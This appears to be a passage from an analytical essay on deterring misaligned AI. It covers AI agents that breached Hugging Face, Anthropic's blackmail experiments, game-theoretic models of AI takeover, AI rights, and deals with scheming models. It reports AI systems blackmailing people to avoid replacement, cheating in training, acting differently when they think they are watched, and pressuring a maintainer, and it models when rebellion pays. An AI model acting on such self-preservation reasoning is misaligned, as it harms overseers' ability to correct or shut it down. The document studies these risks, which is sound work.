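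Sabotage could also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning training data and corrupting a model's weights to produce a disappointing model. But a model that scores badly isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly cheated during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. The training rewarded the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar tricks later. A saboteur who interfered with a model's learning might weaken its safety training more than its skill at hacking. Nobody has published a test of this, so any estimate of how often it would happen is a guess.

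If a foreign intelligence service left a backdoor in a developer's network for sabotage, an AI agent could find it and use it to get out. The agents in July used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet and told one another about flaws they had found.

Covert sabotage would also make real warnings harder to recognise. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed OpenAI's shared software service, and the company treated this as a security problem without seeing the larger danger. A developer that expected foreign saboteurs might blame them for a crash like that and never investigate its own system. The dangers of sabotage grow as the system becomes more capable, so a rival that waits for good evidence before attacking will tend to strike when interference is riskiest.

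### When nobody ordered the attack

Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Both companies were American, and they investigated the attack together. A Chinese electricity company that traced a similar intrusion to an American laboratory might find it much harder to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

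Better attribution wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Investigators who correctly traced the attack to the laboratory's servers would still not know whether a person had ordered it. Alpert argues in *US v China* that the Australian case raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts by AI systems "without a political decision behind them". Retaliation deters by changing political decisions. If nobody made one, a counterattack would punish a government for something it didn't know about, though that government might then supervise its laboratories more closely.

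Two specialists on AI in China spoke to Channel 4 News about the danger of one country misreading an AI accident in another. Zilan Qian, of the think tank GovAI, said each side would need a way to convince the other that its AI agents had acted on their own. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the danger was greater between countries that trusted each other less, because neither could tell a malfunction from a deliberate act.

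MAIM would add to the confusion, because intruders who steal an AI company's passwords and copy its private data are doing what the lower rungs of the escalation ladder describe. If OpenAI's agents had looked for their answers in a Chinese laboratory, China might have concluded that the United States had begun a campaign of sabotage. The United States could make the same mistake about a Chinese model. The Korea Times cites an American security firm's finding that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment.

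An owner's claim that an intrusion was an accident is weak evidence if it comes after the victim complains. Suppose a government thinks that nine in ten such intrusions are deliberate. If innocent owners always plead an accident and guilty ones do so eight times in ten, the plea should raise the government's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 10% to about 12%. But if the owner reports the intrusion before the victim notices it, and half of innocent owners but only one in twenty guilty owners would do so, the estimate should rise to about 53%.

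A channel for reporting incidents would therefore be most useful if developers found their own accidents quickly. When Anthropic told the organisations it had harmed, the two it could reach had not yet noticed anything. Australia had to wait about three months, and the first government-to-government case of this kind could easily involve a similar delay if the laboratory didn't know what its agents had done.

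An agreed description of such events would also help. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary guidance that separates attacks directed by an adversary from "control incidents", in which highly capable agents breach their limits without direction from an operator or adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common international report form covering the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how the owner contained it and what harm followed. The essay's main example is the British test involving Mythos 5, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, though investigators found no resulting harm. A foreign government could check some of the details in such a report against its own records, which would make an honest explanation easier to believe.

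States could also agree to pay for any harm their AI systems cause, intended or not. A 1972 treaty makes a state liable for damage on the ground from any object it launches into space, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would let a government respond to an intrusion without first deciding whether to believe that it was an accident. It would also remove some of the advantage of disguising a deliberate attack as an accident, because the attacker would still have to pay. But no state could pay for an accident that killed a large part of the world's population.

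## Can an AI system itself be deterred?

The threats considered so far target people, who then have to control their AI systems. Governments would rather stop anyone from building a misaligned system, as MAIM is meant to do, but if one escaped its owner's control, they might have to threaten it directly.

A deal requires someone who wants something, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy* points out, and so does a threat. But an AI system need not be conscious to respond to incentives. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers only how a system behaves in pursuit of its goals. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it reliably acts to bring it about.

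### What a threat would need

A threat has to put at risk something its target needs. A system with a long-term goal needs computing power, and it needs to avoid shutdown or retraining, since either would end its pursuit of the goal. A system that only tries to finish its current task is harder to threaten. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, so a threat to delete them a week later would have given them no reason to stop.

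Recent systems could probably understand a threat. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 performed at or above human level on most tests of working out what other people believe. The same skill would help a system recognise a bluff or notice when nobody was watching it.

The system must also expect punishment if it misbehaves and not otherwise. Suppose continued operation is worth 100 to it and shutdown is worth 0. If it behaves, its developer still replaces it with probability a, so behaving is worth 100(1 − a). If it rebels, it succeeds with probability p, so rebelling is worth 100p. Rebellion is the better choice whenever

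p > 1 − a

If the chance of replacement is 20%, the system needs more than an 80% chance of success for rebellion to be worthwhile. If the chance of replacement is 95%, a 6% chance of success is enough. A harsher penalty for rebels would change nothing, because a failed rebel already gets a payoff of 0. A developer could threaten something worse than shutdown, such as training a successor to work against the system's goal, but that would mean building a second dangerous system.

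AI models are normally replaced. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was retiring four models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. A system whose goal would take decades should therefore expect to be replaced before achieving it, however well it behaves, which puts a close to 1. A system whose goal would take a week also has little to lose, because being shut down a month from now wouldn't affect that goal. Threats work best on a system that has a long-term goal and a realistic prospect of being allowed to pursue it.

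When a model has many copies, it is unclear who would lose from a punishment. If thousands of copies share a goal and can coordinate, Salib and Goldstein suggest treating them as one decision-maker. Shutting down a single copy then does that decision-maker little harm, so the threat has to cover nearly all of them. This is hard, because if 1,000 copies each had an independent 1% chance of escaping a shutdown, at least one would almost certainly survive. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND study suggesting that people might have to shut down the whole internet to stop a rogue system. If each copy instead pursued only its own task, punishing one for what another did would deter neither.

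### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models had access to the emails of a fictional company, which showed that the company might replace them. In the best-known version, the emails also showed that the executive behind the plan was having an affair, so the model could threaten to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of AI agents that cover up crimes, summarises this set-up.

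Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of test runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In versions of the test that the researchers had adapted for particular models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 9%.

The researchers varied whether the models faced replacement and whether their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. With neither pressure, the models almost never used blackmail. Either one alone led some models to use it. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was a test.

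The results suggest that the prospect of shutdown can provoke the harm that a threat of shutdown is supposed to prevent. But the company in the story planned to replace the model however it behaved, and was not trying to deter it. So a was close to 1, and blackmail was worth trying even if it had only a small chance of working. The experiments therefore support Schelling's view that a threat needs an implied promise, in this case to keep the model running if it behaved well. They leave open whether a conditional threat would have worked.

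They are also weak evidence about how AI systems behave in ordinary use. The researchers invented the company and left the model few ways to protect its goal without causing harm. In another version, which Anthropic itself called "highly improbable", an executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and models often failed to report the emergency. The models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which a character learns a compromising secret and uses it. All of the models tested are now more than a year old.

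Newer models seem to do better. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios, with instructions ranging from strict safety rules to permissive ones. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have substantially reduced such behaviour in their recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But according to a comment on the study, the latest models from both companies seem very good at telling a test from real use, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic regards its training changes as necessary steps but the problem as unsolved.

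In the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic (2026) searched for new failures in simulations with models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because they deliberately looked for serious misbehaviour, their results do not measure how often it happens. They also cite a real case in which an autonomous AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Nobody had threatened to replace the agent, so removing the threat of shutdown would not prevent every case of this kind.

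### Why each side might strike first

The blackmail scenario involves one cornered model and one company, while Salib and Goldstein consider a case in which a whole society and a capable, misaligned AI system each have reason to fear the other. They treat humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans includes shutting a system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An attack by the system means permanently disempowering humanity. In each cell below, the first number is the AI system's payoff and the second is humanity's.

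| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI system attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **The AI system leaves humans alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the system gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

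Salib and Goldstein give a commercial reason why humans would attack an AI system that was leaving them alone. A system whose goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company switches the first one off. The company gets all the benefit of the better system, but everyone bears the risk that the old one will resist. The law also favors the company, because the system is its property.

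In this game, laws against misconduct by AI systems have no effect, because a system that expects humans to destroy it anyway has no reason to fear a penalty. This case is the earlier formula with *a* = 1.

The result depends on the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better. In the model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans lose the benefits a cooperative system provides if they shut it down, so they prefer to trust it if they expect it to cooperate. Trust is stable if the system would gain less by fighting than by cooperating. Otherwise, humans move first to shut it down and it fights back. Which model is more accurate depends largely on whether developers would keep running a useful but imperfectly aligned system once a better one was ready, and so far they have usually moved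 on to the better one.

### Rights as a way to make threats work

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems more to lose. They first consider a basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted. In their example, this raises the system's payoff from obeying humans who exploit it from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The system then prefers to obey, because attacking would bring only 1,000. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the system the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Every such protection also lowers the humans' payoff, so a system would have good reason to doubt that they would keep it.

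They therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades would earn each side more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack. A system that attacked would lose all its later trades, so it would gain more by staying at peace.

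Property also makes ordinary penalties possible. A court could fine a system that committed fraud or bar it from a market, and match the penalty to the offence. If deletion is the only threat, people can't punish a small offence differently from a large one, and a system that has already committed an offence has no reason to stop.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which gives future gains less weight than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, this means the system must think there is less than about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3%. If the system doubts that humans will keep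 their side of the deal for long, no number of promised trades will make peace the better choice.

Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Suppose peaceful trade would bring each side 10,000. A system would not attack as long as it thought the chance of a human attack was below about 83%. If trade were worth only 6,000, the limit would be 50%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant rights before systems are dangerous, so that the systems have evidence of how humans treat them.

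The arrangement also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could continue even if AI systems were better than people at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 for an hour's work on her taxes even if she could do it in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI system short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, it would compete with people for something they need to live, and it might do best by taking it from them.

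Rights could also help a system grow strong enough that it no longer needs peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would make their other rights conditional on not acquiring weapons. Critics worry that rights would also make it illegal to shut a system down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that due process and the principles courts use to balance human rights would allow a shutdown procedure at least as safe as one for AI systems without rights. That seems possible if people can pause a system before holding a hearing, as police can arrest a suspect before a trial. A pause also keeps the system's weights intact, so the system would have less reason to resist it than deletion.

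*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) raises a harder objection. If people disagree about whether an AI system is a person, treating it as property may wrong it, but granting it full human rights could mean that even safety tests violate those rights. Salib and Goldstein avoid part of this problem by justifying a smaller set of rights on grounds of human safety alone.

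*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligence would seize power mainly because humans can switch it off, and that systems would stay loyal to the arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another. But a penalty that no court can impose doesn't deter anyone, so people would be giving up their strongest threat and relying almost entirely on the system's gratitude or self-interest.

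Treating humanity as a single player also hides a weakest-link problem. If one company broke a contract with an AI system, or one country refused to recognise such contracts, every AI system could have reason to doubt other companies and countries.

### Deals with systems that can't win

A developer can offer its own AI system a deal without any country changing its laws. Researchers call a misaligned system a "schemer" if it hides its aims and works against its developers. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying a schemer to reveal its misalignment and cooperate, which could help prevent more dangerous systems from taking over later. Its example is a laboratory in March 2028 that has automated its software engineering, is about to build a stronger model, and does not know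 whether its current one is scheming.

A deal is more attractive to a system that has little chance of taking over. Suppose a takeover would be worth 100 to the system and its chance of success is 2%, so continuing to scheme is worth 2. If the developer offers something worth 10, and the system thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will keep its promise, the offer is worth 5 and the system should accept. If its chance of taking over were 90%, scheming would be worth 90, and the developer would have to offer more than 180, which is more than a takeover itself is worth. *Making deals with early schemers* acknowledges that systems powerful enough to take over would probably refuse.

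Some systems might be satisfied with a very small share of resources. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a system may gain less and less from each additional resource. If the value it gets grows with the square root of its resources, 1% of all resources gives it 10% of the value of having everything. The comment also suggests varying the training data between generations, so that a misaligned system can't count on its successors to share its goals. The system would then have less reason to refuse a deal in the hope that a later model would achieve those goals.

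Promises are hard for an AI system to believe, though. *Being honest with AIs* explains that humans control much of what a system remembers and perceives, so it can't easily check what they tell it. A system that has learned about the blackmail experiments from its training data also has good reason to think that an offer or a threat is another test. Developers who want systems to believe them may need to reserve a kind of statement that they never use in experiments, and keep to that rule for years.

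*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon, because these don't depend on anyone keeping a long-term promise. A developer could also give the payment to a trust whose trustees have a legal duty to spend it on the system's behalf, so that the developer can't take it back. Neither method protects the developer from paying for false confessions. To avoid that, it would need to pay for evidence it could verify, such as a flaw the system had hidden in code.

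Deals can also correct a threat's worst side effect, which is that it hides evidence developers need about whether their system is misaligned. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it is. If half of misaligned systems would misbehave within two years without a threat, two years without misbehavior would lower the estimate to 33%. If a threat prevents 95% of misaligned systems from misbehaving in that time, the same record lowers it only to 49%. An offer of payment gives a misaligned system a reason to reveal its misalignment while the threat still restrains it.

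### Systems that could win

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals. A moderate-power system has roughly human abilities, with a wide margin on either side, and might win or lose a conflict. A high-power system could overcome all resistance while losing little. Threats and rights matter mainly for moderate-power systems.

The shift from moderate to high power is gradual. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40% of the total to each. Both prefer a settlement that gives them more. If the system's chance of winning rises to 99%, war is worth about 79% to it, and humans would have to leave it about that much unless trade gave it another reason for peace. If it could also win without destroying anything, it would want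 99%.

People can slow this process by making victory less valuable. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI system tried to take over. Losing those chips would hurt the system much more than it would hurt people. In the example, if a takeover would destroy 60% of what the system wanted instead of 20%, a war it had a 99% chance of winning would be worth only about 40% of what it wanted. But a capable system would try to disable the mechanism first, and a terrorist or a hostile state might set it off. People would have no threat left against a system that could disable the mechanism and needed nothing from them.

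Those who think deterrence buys time can point out that the first dangerous systems will probably be only moderately powerful. Salib and Goldstein argue that such systems would attack almost at once if they had no rights, so giving them rights would at worst delay the conflict. If each year of delay gave researchers a 20% chance of learning how to align the system, two years would give them a 36% chance. They could also use the time to develop better ways of detecting misalignment. Anthropic already uses one such method, which turns a model's internal calculations into readable text.

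The opposing argument is that a threat restrains a system only while the system has reason to fear it. Suppose a system will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%, and that chance is 5% this year, 30% next year and 90% the year after. It behaves well for two years and attacks in the third, when humans are less able to stop it and trust it more because of its good behaviour. Salib and Goldstein concede that giving AI systems rights could make things worse in this way if a moderate-power system used its wealth to become a high-power one. People might have been able to defeat it while its power was still moderate, even if with heavy losses.

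This objection is the stronger one if people treat the quiet years as proof that the system is safe. People have to use those years to find out what the system is trying to do and to keep it from gaining power faster than they learn to control it. Competition between developers makes both difficult.
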